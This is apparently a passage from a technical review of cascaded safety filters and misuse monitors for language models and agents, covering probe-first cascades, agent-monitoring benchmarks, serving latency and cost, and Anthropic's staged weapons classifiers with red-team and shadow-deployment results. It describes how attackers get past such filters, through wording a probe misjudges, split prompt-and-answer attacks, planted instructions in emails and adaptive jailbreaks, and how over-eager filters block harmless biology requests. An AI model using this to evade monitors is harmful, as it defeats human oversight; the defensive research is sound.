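The Gemini results support the same conclusion. The probe missed fewer published jailbreaks and long attacks than Flash, but more multi-turn and disguised attacks. However, the cascade benefits from Flash's strength on disguised attacks only if the probe gives those attacks middling scores.

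*Agentic Security* (2026) calculates how false alarms change when both stages make the same mistakes. In an example with 1,000 items, 50 of which are targets, a first stage with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate flags 45 targets and 285 harmless items, so 14% of its flags are correct. If a second stage with 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate makes independent errors, it leaves about 38 targets and 29 harmless items, and 57% of the flags are correct. If it instead repeats the first stage's verdict on half of the flagged items and judges the rest independently, only 21% are correct. If it always repeats the verdict, the share stays at 14%, and the operator pays for a second stage that removes no false alarms.

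The paper therefore recommends a second stage that comes from a different provider or uses a different type of evidence, and warns against using the same model with two prompts. A probe and a language model use different evidence, internal states and text, so they need not come from different models. In the Gemini study, the probe used the states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Flash was also the best second stage. A probe fitted to thousands of labelled examples seems to make different mistakes from the same model following written instructions, though the study doesn't report how much their errors overlapped.

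### Monitoring agents as they work

An AI agent can take dozens of steps in one session, so a detector is of limited use if it flags the session only after the damage is done. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures timing as well as recall. The benchmark, released in October, has about 6,200 records of agent sessions. In some, a user spreads a harmful task over several requests. In others, the agent encounters a harmful instruction in material it reads, such as an email. A flag is timely if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the harm.

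The monitors were language models that read the session's text, and none were probes or cascades. The table gives results for Gemma 4 26B at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless sessions.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: recall | Split tasks: timely | Planted instructions: recall | Planted instructions: timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message, without context | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
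| Overall purpose of the tasks, with full context | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | – |
| Agent's current action, with full context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations extracted from the session | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

A monitor that looked for a harmful overall purpose was excellent at detecting one type of misuse but no better than guessing on the other. Judging the agent's actions worked on both, which is useful to know when writing a second-stage prompt. Most untimely flags on split tasks came too early, often on preparatory steps. The timely shares are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. With thresholds chosen separately from the test data, Gemma's timely share on split tasks fell by about 12 points on average.

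Refusals caused many false alarms. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

Text monitors are also expensive in long sessions. Pramod and colleagues give a cost formula that counts every token a monitor reads, including the tokens it rereads at each step if it needs the full context. For 70 messages of 200 tokens, reading each message once takes 14,000 tokens, but rereading everything after each message takes 497,000. Reusing stored computation reduces the cost but doesn't eliminate it.

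A probe can avoid the rereading by keeping a running summary. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI published such a probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026). The probe has about 350,000 parameters, while the company's model Beam has 501 billion and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The probe updates its summary and score after every token. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of agent sessions, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation.

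The researchers compared it with three general-purpose language models that judged each chunk from a written policy. They set every threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration sample. On new sessions, the results were:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
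| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The headline comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, overstates the probe's lead for an operator who only wants to know which sessions are harmful, because the probe and Kimi K3 performed almost equally when scored by session. At a stricter setting that aimed to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions, compared with 73.3% for GLM and 64.9% for Kimi. The probe's clearest advantage is in finding the harmful part of a session, and this advantage remained when the researchers compared the monitors over the same range of false positive rates.

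The probe was also trained on labels produced by the same process as the test labels, while the language models had only the written policy. On a separate test of single requests, all three language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates. They also raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, where the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

Alfano and colleagues tested the probe without a second stage. A language model in that role would have to read only the 18 coding sessions that the probe flagged, and it would probably clear most of them, since Kimi K3 flagged just one of the 3,217 sessions. But Kimi, unlike the probe, judged each session as a whole, and nobody has measured how adding a second stage would affect recall.

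The probe does about 0.0015% as much arithmetic as Beam, but it slowed a working system by more than that. The researchers ran Beam on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, output per second fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth GPU to itself, output fell by only 0.6%. But the operator then pays for five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU falls by about 20%, compared with 4.8% when the probe shares a GPU.

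### Attackers who respond to the filter

All of these tests use prompts or sessions fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can see that a request has failed and try another. Alfano and colleagues came closest to testing this by replaying attacks that an automated attacker had already used on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. Counting flagged attempts as blocked reduced this to 0.56%, though 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours still had at least one success that the probe missed. The attacker had been working against Beam's own safeguards and received no feedback from the probe; with that feedback, it might have concentrated on those 16 behaviours.

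Kramár and colleagues' system informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but they write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Pramod and colleagues say that a good score on their benchmark shows nothing about robustness to a deliberate adversary.

An attacker can get past a cascade by finding wording that the probe confidently misjudges, because the language model never sees what the probe clears. This weakness doesn't show up in average error rates. McKenzie and colleagues found that single words could mislead their probe. It rated a harmless message about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because the message contained "emergency", and the rating changed when they removed the word. An attacker would look for the opposite error, a high-stakes message that the probe rates as low-stakes. Measuring how easy such errors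 are to find requires people or programs to attack the complete cascade and see its responses, which none of these studies did.

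## Measurements of latency on serving systems

Most of the savings so far have been in money or computation. Users also care how long they wait, and a cascade can shorten the average wait while lengthening the longest waits.

### The average and the slowest tenth

If the first stage of a cascade takes 0.3 seconds, the second takes 3 seconds, and 10% of items are escalated, the mean wait is 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 seconds. That is a fifth of the wait if every item went straight to the second stage. But escalated items go through both stages in turn, so the slowest 10% take 3.3 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds longer than if they had gone straight to the second stage.

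Whether the cascade improves on the expensive stage alone depends on the deadline. If users give up after one second, the cascade answers 90% of them in time and the expensive stage alone answers none. If the deadline is 3.1 seconds, the expensive stage alone answers everyone in time and the cascade still answers only 90%.

Operators often track the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish. In this example it is 3.3 seconds at any escalation rate above 5%, and 0.3 seconds below that. Cutting the escalation rate from 10% to 6% lowers the mean to 0.48 seconds but doesn't change the 95th percentile. If the rate rises from 4% to 6%, the mean increases only from 0.42 to 0.48 seconds, while the 95th percentile increases from 0.3 to 3.3 seconds.

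The slow cases matter more when one task needs many calls at once. If a program sends 20 items through the cascade in parallel and needs all the answers, it waits 3.3 seconds whenever at least one item escalates, which happens 88% of the time. If it sends the items one after another, the average latency matters more, and the total time falls from 60 seconds to about 12.

The discussion so far leaves out queues. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) estimates how many requests a server handles at once using Little's law, which multiplies the arrival rate by the time each request takes. At 10 requests a second and 3 seconds each, an expensive model has 30 requests in progress. If only a tenth of requests escalate to it, it has about three, and each may finish sooner because it shares the hardware with fewer others. To get this speedup, the operator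 has to keep the same amount of hardware, which gives up some of the cost saving.

### Starting both stages at once

If both stages start together, the 10% of items that are escalated take 3 seconds instead of 3.3, and the mean falls slightly, from 0.6 to 0.57 seconds. If the expensive stage runs to the end on every item, the cascade saves no money. If the system cancels the expensive stage as soon as the cheap stage settles an item, the expensive stage still runs for a tenth of its usual time on the other 90% of items. Its total running time then rises from 10% to 19% of what it would be without a cascade.

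Safety checks are better suited to running in parallel with the main model, because they let nearly every request through and an early start wastes work only on the requests they block. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs input checks this way by default. According to its documentation, the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check fails. An operator can discard unwanted text but can't undo some tool actions, such as sending an email. OpenAI's developer guide recommends checking first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

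### Checking before, during or after the answer

A system can screen an answer after generating all of it but before showing it to the user. The check then has the full context, but the user sees nothing while the answer is generated, which takes ten seconds for 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second. Checking after delivery adds no delay, but it can only help the operator respond to harm, for example by suspending an account.

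Checking during generation is a compromise. By default, Amazon's Bedrock service scans each piece of an answer before releasing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as more accurate but slower than the asynchronous mode. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next, and releases only sentences that pass. It caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and added little delay. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers, or about one in 13, which is too many for blocking answers outright.

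A check made partway through an answer has no access to the rest of it. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this is why such checks commonly block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss jailbreaks. Models' written reasoning is even harder to check. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a detector that scores every token raised its first flag in the right sentence in nearly 86% of unsafe answers. When the text included the model's reasoning, the detector caught only about 67% of cases within the first 128 tokens.

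A cascade suits this setting because most answers can be generated without a pause. *PGuard* (2026) describes a design that uses the model's internal states to score every token and escalates only flagged content to a slower guard model that reasons about it.

### Speculative cascades

An ordinary cascade must finish the small model's answer before starting the large model's. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) removes most of this wait by having the two models work on the same answer in short blocks.

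Speculative cascades build on speculative decoding. Like LayerSkip, speculative decoding drafts text and then checks it, but a small model writes the drafts and a large one checks each block in one pass. If the small model gives a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it p, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, the system substitutes another token and starts a new block. This rule guarantees that the text has the same distribution as the large model's own output, but it can reject good drafts. *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) gives the example of a question about Buzz Aldrin. The small model's answer starts with "Buzz" and the large model's with "Edwin". Both answers are correct, but a strict check rejects the draft at its first word.

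A speculative cascade replaces the strict check in speculative decoding with an escalation rule applied to each token. One version accepts a drafted token if its probability under the large model is at least 1 − α times that of the large model's most likely token. Suppose the large model gives "Edwin" a probability of 0.5 and "Buzz" 0.4, and the small model gives "Buzz" 0.8. If the small model drafts "Buzz", speculative decoding accepts it half the time. With α at 0.3, the speculative cascade always accepts it, because 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.35.

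Another version compares the two models' confidence. An ordinary cascade would have to run the large model first to do this, but here the large model has already scored the draft. The rule escalates if the large model's highest probability exceeds the small model's by more than α times the distance between their distributions. That distance is the chance that the large model's check would reject the draft, so the difference in confidence must be bigger where a rejection is more likely.

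The table shows how many times faster each method was than a T5 model with 3 billion parameters at the same output quality. The small model had 77 million parameters, and each block had five tokens.

| Method | Translation | One-sentence summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cascade, whole answers | 2.46 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Speculative decoding, relaxed check | 2.17 | 1.28 | 2.07 |
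| Speculative cascade, comparing confidence | 2.61 | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Speculative cascade, checking each token | 2.50 | 1.40 | 1.89 |

On both kinds of summary, the ordinary cascade was slower than the large model alone. The speculative cascades were always faster, but often only modestly faster than relaxed speculative decoding.

Narasimhan and colleagues timed one request at a time and note that their method needs more total computation than an ordinary cascade, since the large model scores every block. A quiet server has enough spare computing power to absorb that extra work, but a busy one does not, much as batching reduces the gains from early exit. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect for ordinary speculative decoding on vLLM, a widely used serving program. On school mathematics, one method's speed-up over normal generation fell from 1.73 times to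 1.21 times as the batch grew from 1 request to 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) tests a related method on a coding agent. That method was more than 2.5 times as fast as normal generation for single requests but slower in batches of more than 32. Speculative cascades reject fewer drafts, so they may keep more of their speed-up in large batches, but neither study tested them.

### Cascadia

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *CASCADIA*, studied a company that runs every model in a cascade on its own GPUs. The thresholds determine how many requests reach each model, and therefore how many GPUs each model needs. The number of GPUs determines the delay, which in turn affects the best choice of thresholds. Their system, Cascadia, chooses the thresholds and the division of GPUs together. For each set of thresholds, an optimisation program divides the GPUs to minimise the slowest model's 95th-percentile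 delay. An outer search tries different thresholds to find the best trade-offs between delay and answer quality.

They tested it on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs with DeepSeek models of 7, 70 and 671 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the cascade escalated answers that scored below a threshold. These are the plans that Cascadia chose:

| Quality target | Trace | Requests reaching 70B | Requests reaching 671B | GPUs for 7B, 70B, 671B |
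|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 94% | 50% | 4, 8, 20 |
| 85 | 1 | 62% | 21% | 4, 12, 16 |
| 80 | 1 | 54% | 11% | 6, 14, 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 31% | 3% | 8, 16, 8 |
| 80 | 3 | 23% | 0% | 18, 14, 0 |
| 70 | 3 | 5% | 0% | 24, 8, 0 |

On the first trace (a recorded or simulated stream of requests), with a target of 90, the smallest model gives the final answer for only 6% of requests, and half of all requests wait for three models to run in turn. With a target of 80, the share that waits for three models falls to 11%.

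Jiang and colleagues measured the tightest deadline that each system could meet for 95% of requests, as a multiple of the average time for a single request. On the third trace with a target of 85, the multiple was 11.88 for the largest model alone and 3.75 for Cascadia. On average, Cascadia met deadlines 2.8 times as tight as a single model could and handled three times as many requests. Compared with CascadeServe, an earlier cascade system, both factors were 1.7. Dividing the GPUs equally among the models cut Cascadia's performance by a factor of 1.7 on average, which means that much of the gain depends on GPU allocation as well as escalation.

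These results overstate the cascade's performance. GPT-4o both decides which answers to escalate and scores the final quality, so the cascade keeps exactly the answers that GPT-4o rates well. The throughput figures also leave out the work of judging, because GPT-4o doesn't run on the 32 GPUs. An operator would need a much cheaper judge, which would probably be less accurate and cause more needless escalations or lower quality.

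Tests on real GPUs capture queues, batching and memory limits, but their traffic is often artificial. Jiang and colleagues drew their traces from MT-Bench, which contains only 80 two-turn conversations (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, *MultiTurnRoute*, 2026). Cascadia can recalculate its plan and reload models within minutes, which is fast enough if demand changes by the hour, but *MOLT* (2026) describes a 24-billion-parameter model whose working memory for requests in progress could more than triple within ten seconds. A test with steady simulated traffic would not show how a cascade performs during such a surge.

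### Idle hardware

Cascadia's plan for the second trace gives the largest model a quarter of the GPUs to serve 3% of requests. Calculating costs from a price per call would give a very different picture. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model's weights take up about 335 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of four of these GPUs, and they take up the same space regardless of how many requests arrive.

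Suppose one copy of a large model needs 8 GPUs and answers 10 requests a second. A service with 50 requests a second needs five copies, or 40 GPUs. A cascade that escalates 3% of requests sends the large model only 1.5 requests a second, but the operator must still keep one whole copy. The large model's traffic therefore falls by 97%, but its hardware falls by only 80%. A service with 8 requests a second needs only one copy even without a cascade, so the cascade saves no GPUs and adds those for the small model.

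Measurements from 2026 suggest that idle capacity is normal even without a cascade. *ROSE* (2026) reports that GPUs serving language models used 18.9% of their computing capacity on average, while traffic peaked at 1.7 times its daily average. A fleet sized exactly for that peak would be 59% busy on average, so most of the idleness must have other causes. *C2CServe* (2026) reports that in a three-week record of 89 models at Alibaba, the typical model in use was idle in 96% of hours. Splitting traffic among several models makes this worse. *SUN* (2026) explains that a server can't batch requests for different models together, so rarely used models leave their GPUs underused while popular ones build up queues.

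An operator can lend out idle GPUs and take them back when needed. *ModelLess* (2026) estimates that releasing a service's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request would free 47.8% of GPU time across a group of mostly little-used services. The estimate assumes that a service can restart in five seconds. In a cascade, that restart would delay an escalated request, which in the opening example would then take 8.3 seconds instead of 3.3. Customers who pay a provider per call avoid most of these problems because the provider shares its hardware among many customers.

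### Losing the stored prompt

Price per call is also misleading when a conversation is long. Each new turn resends everything before it, and providers store the processed text to avoid processing it again. They commonly charge about a tenth of the normal input price for stored text. A different model can't use the stored text and has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

If a model costs $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 per million cached ones, continuing a 50,000-token conversation costs 1.5 cents for the history. Switching to a model at $1 per million costs 5 cents, although its list price is a third as high. Kumar and Pandey (2026) state in *TurnCost* that switching saves money only if the cheap model's normal input price is below the expensive model's price for cached text. With the usual 90% discount, the expensive model's normal input price must be more than 10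 times the cheap model's.

They applied this to 600 recorded sessions of coding agents, with median lengths of 60 to 134 turns, depending on the agent. In their simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from storage, and ignoring this overstated the cost about sevenfold. When storage worked only half the time, the overstatement fell to a factor of 1.45. Handing some turns to a model at 5% of the expensive model's list price saved up to 14.7%. Handing them to a model at 20% of the list price lost money, despite the apparent 80% discount.

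Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in what providers charged for chats run through a pool of Claude, Gemini and Qwen models. With a router that ignored the conversation's history, 1,000 turns cost $1.65 and 11% of the input was already in storage. With a router that took account of each model's stored text, the cost fell to $1.14 and the stored share rose to 32%. The second router also predicted quality better, so storage explains only part of the cost difference. The billing test did not include chats that stayed with one model throughout, so it doesn't show whether switching models was worthwhile.

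Switching models during a conversation is sometimes better than staying with one. *Switchcraft* (2026) replayed conversations in which an agent calls software tools. A rule that favoured staying with the current model cost 7.3% more than choosing afresh at every turn, at similar accuracy, even after allowing for stored text. Choosing once, at the first turn, cut the cost by 19.2% but lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

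## A production safety filter: Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic has published cost, refusal and attack figures for four successive versions of the filter that stops its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, released in January 2026, compares all four versions, the last two of which are cascades.

### Reading the whole exchange

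The first version, from 2025, used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read Claude's answer without the prompt. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

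Neither classifier checked the prompt and answer together. Attackers exploited this with prompts and answers that looked harmless separately but were harmful in combination. The researchers replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes it. They fine-tuned it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small general-purpose model. The old system had used an even smaller model to check answers, so the new one cost 50% more to run, but red-teamers (people invited to attack the system) found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query.

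### The first cascade

To reduce compute, the researchers added a smaller classifier as a first stage. It was an internal model about a third the size of the second stage, a new exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A flag from the first stage only escalated the exchange to the second, so the researchers could set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their red-teaming data.

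The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the first costs about 0.33 units and escalation adds an average of 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, matching the share reported in the paper. Escalating fewer exchanges could save little more, so making the system much cheaper required a much less expensive first stage.

### A probe in front

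The final version uses a linear probe on Claude's internal states as its first stage. As in the detection tests, the probe adds almost no computation.

The probe must give a score after every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers instead weighted each position by the exponential of its score, so a position that scores 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −4. In harmful exchanges, the probe then learns mainly from the most suspicious passages. In harmless ones, a single confident false alarm dominates the training, as it should, because one flag is enough to stop an answer. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger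 a flag. On stored attacks, the probe did best with both changes and worst with neither.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm and a positive score means a higher chance. Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange. If the probe gives only 1, the final score is −0.35 and the system allows the exchange.

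A high probe score can therefore outweigh the second-stage classifier, which recovers some attacks that the classifier would miss. In the million-item example, the second stage made the final decision. But an exchange that never reaches the probe's threshold still goes through without a second check, so the first stage limits recall as before.

Combining scores helps if the two detectors make different mistakes. On stored attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The combination also let fewer attacks through than either detector alone, and weighting the two scores equally worked nearly as well as the best weighting.

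The table compares the four versions, with compute shown relative to the two-classifier version. A serious finding is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | First cascade | Probe-first cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative compute | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
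| Production queries refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious findings | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Findings per million queries | 18.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.1 |

### Where the saving came from

The headline result is a 40-fold cut in computation, from 150 units to 3.5. Much of that cut does not come from staging, because the baseline is the older exchange classifier, built on Haiku 3.5.

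The paper attributes a threefold cost reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, so running that classifier on every exchange would have cost about 50 units. The first cascade cost 27.8 units, which means that adding a first stage cut the cost by a factor of only about 1.8. The rest of the 5.4-fold saving came from the newer model and more efficient software.

By the same calculation, the probe-first cascade uses about one-fourteenth of the compute needed to run the updated classifier on all traffic (3.5 divided by 50). The factors of 1.8 and 14 are calculated from the paper's figures, and the paper doesn't report them itself. The factor of 14 is a fairer measure of staging than the factor of 40, because both setups use the same classifier.

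The escalation rate, about 5.5% of production traffic, provides a rough check. It implies an 18-fold saving if the probe is free and every exchange costs the same to classify. A 14-fold saving would require escalated exchanges to cost about a quarter more than average, perhaps because they are longer. Alternatively, the updated classifier may have reduced costs by somewhat less than a factor of three, in which case staging accounts for more of the saving in both cascades, about 2.3-fold in the first and 18-fold in the second.

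Nearly nine tenths of the eightfold saving between the two cascades came from replacing the first-stage model with a probe. The first cascade used 27.8 units, about 21.4 on the first stage and 6.4 on the second. The probe removed nearly all of the 21.4, and cutting escalations from 10% to 5.5% of traffic reduced the 6.4 to about 3.5.

If the two-classifier version adds 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, the first cascade adds about 6.6% and the final one about 0.8%. The final cascade therefore uses about an eighth as much compute as the first, but the saving is only about 6% of the compute needed to run Claude. Anthropic gives a similar figure for the final version, roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, since the second-stage classifier needs the same compute whichever model it is used with.

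Using the probe alone would take the least compute. With each detector set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the probe stopped nearly as many stored attacks as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. None of the four versions that red-teamers attacked relied on a probe alone, so it is unknown how well one would stop people who keep changing their approach.

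### The hundredfold figure

The paper also reports that, at one setting of the probe's threshold, the cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation. This result comes from replaying about 7,000 exchanges that red-teamers had produced earlier. The researchers varied the threshold and calculated the computation used and the share of successful attacks at each setting.

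The 100-fold and 40-fold figures have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. The 100-fold saving is relative to the newer Haiku classifier, so it can be compared with the factor of 14 calculated above. The gap between 14 and 100 comes mostly from the escalation rate. If the probe uses almost no compute, a 100-fold saving requires escalating only about 1% of exchanges, and the production system escalated 5.5%.

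A threshold that works on recorded attacks may also be too lax for new ones. The attacks in this test could not adapt to the filter, and the researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. They also used the test data to choose the weights for combining scores, but this probably matters little, because equal weights did about as well. The 100-fold figure is best read as what an operator would save if attackers only repeated old attacks.

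### A month of shadow deployment

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the final version in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It processed real exchanges and recorded which ones it would have refused, without refusing any.

Shadow deployment removes a major weakness of replay tests, where researchers choose the mix of items. Out of every million production exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000, and the system would have refused about 500. After the second stage, then, the system would have cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. These figures reflect what users ask, including long and unusual requests that a benchmark might leave out, so they are good evidence about cost and about how often the filter would interrupt people. Operators can also test a threshold without harming users if it is badly set.

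The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, harmful or not. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly the same if harmful queries are very rare. The 87% drop Anthropic reports is relative to the original 2025 system, which refused 0.38%. Relative to the later implementation of the two-classifier design in the table, which refused 0.073%, the drop is 32%. Compared with the first cascade, refusals rose by more than a third, from 0.036% to 0.05%. The versions ran at different times and on different models, so the rise may reflect a change in traffic rather than in the filter.

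Shadow deployment can't show how many harmful exchanges the filter missed. Nobody labelled the traffic, and a filter that caught every attack could have the same refusal rate as one that caught none. Labelling a random sample would hardly help. If one in a million of the cleared exchanges were harmful, people would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

It also can't show how people respond to a refusal, because nobody receives one. With the filter switched on, some attackers would reword their requests and try again, and some legitimate users would give up or go to a competitor.

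### Evidence from red-teaming

Anthropic had noted in an earlier study that probes still needed testing against attackers who adapt. Its red-teaming campaigns tested the whole cascade against such attackers, offering participants a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a method that would get detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They made one serious finding, which took 30 hours, but no attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Four attacks on the two-classifier version had succeeded at this, after an average of 27 hours each, as had one attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

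The counts of serious findings (13, 2, 5 and 1) are too small to rank the versions. If the final version were as vulnerable as the first cascade, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 serious findings on average, and one or none about half the time. If it were as vulnerable as the old two-classifier version, they would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is somewhat better. The three versions that read it all had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the version that doesn't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about one time in 20. That calculation treats every query as independent, but one participant may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the true uncertainty is greater.

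The test conditions also changed between versions. The two-classifier version guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. The researchers expected the change of model to matter little, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For both cascades, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking criteria, which probably made attacks easier to develop. They also raised the reward for attacks that worked on every question and lowered it for narrower ones, so a participant whose method worked on six questions had less reason to submit it, although it would have counted as a serious finding. These changes push the counts in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

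The bounty programme also doesn't reach the most capable attackers. No participant found an attack on the first cascade that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, seems to find new jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's other channels do, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report. A month in which the bounty programme finds no such attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

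### Changes and failures in 2026

The January paper describes one version of a filter that Anthropic has changed repeatedly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it made these changes both to strengthen the classifiers and to cut costs, and that it generally ran a dedicated bounty before a significant change. It knew of no public jailbreak since May 2025 that worked across the whole range of weapons questions, but it had learned of others privately, and fixing those took longer than it had hoped.

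A filter can also fail because traffic never reaches it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from the August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no flags to review.

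Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent on those platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Measuring the classifiers' accuracy could not have revealed this gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that infrastructure bugs can have the same effect as a jailbreak, and recommends testing the system end to end.

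Users of newer models noticed false alarms more than misses. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the biology classifier to block almost every biology question. The system passes a blocked request to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead of refusing it. This makes a false alarm less harmful, which justifies flagging more requests. In the earlier example with no second stage, where a miss was ten times as harmful as a false alarm, halving the harm of a false alarm would lower the threshold for flagging from 9.1% to 4.8%.

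The filter still intervened too often for many customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company addressed the problem by rewriting the classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retraining it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85%. Anthropic reduced false alarms by better defining what the classifier should flag, without adding another stage or changing the threshold.

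Anthropic makes the same trade-off in cybersecurity through what it calls a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

Anthropic has also resumed looking for misuse that its real-time filter misses. In May 2025 it reported that it was monitoring traffic offline, with classifiers that could be more accurate than the filter because they had looser limits on time and computation. This monitoring could identify jailbreaks in use or measure how often people discovered new ones. By February 2026 Anthropic had given this work less priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs less computation, which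 Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude for a short safety assessment of the conversation. Claude has already processed the text, so the check requires only a brief instruction and a few tokens of output.

On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, 20 times the rate of refusals in the December trial. This is far too many for a filter that blocks answers, but manageable for a check that ranks conversations for human review. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the check has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not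 identified.

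## Trials and company reports from other deployed systems

Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment measured costs and refusals on real traffic but changed nothing for users. A company can learn more by turning on a cascade for some users and comparing them with the rest.

### How strong a company's evidence can be

The strongest evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns live requests, users or customers to the cascade or the old system and runs both over the same weeks. A price cut or a busy month then affects both groups, so any difference in cost comes from the change of system or from chance.

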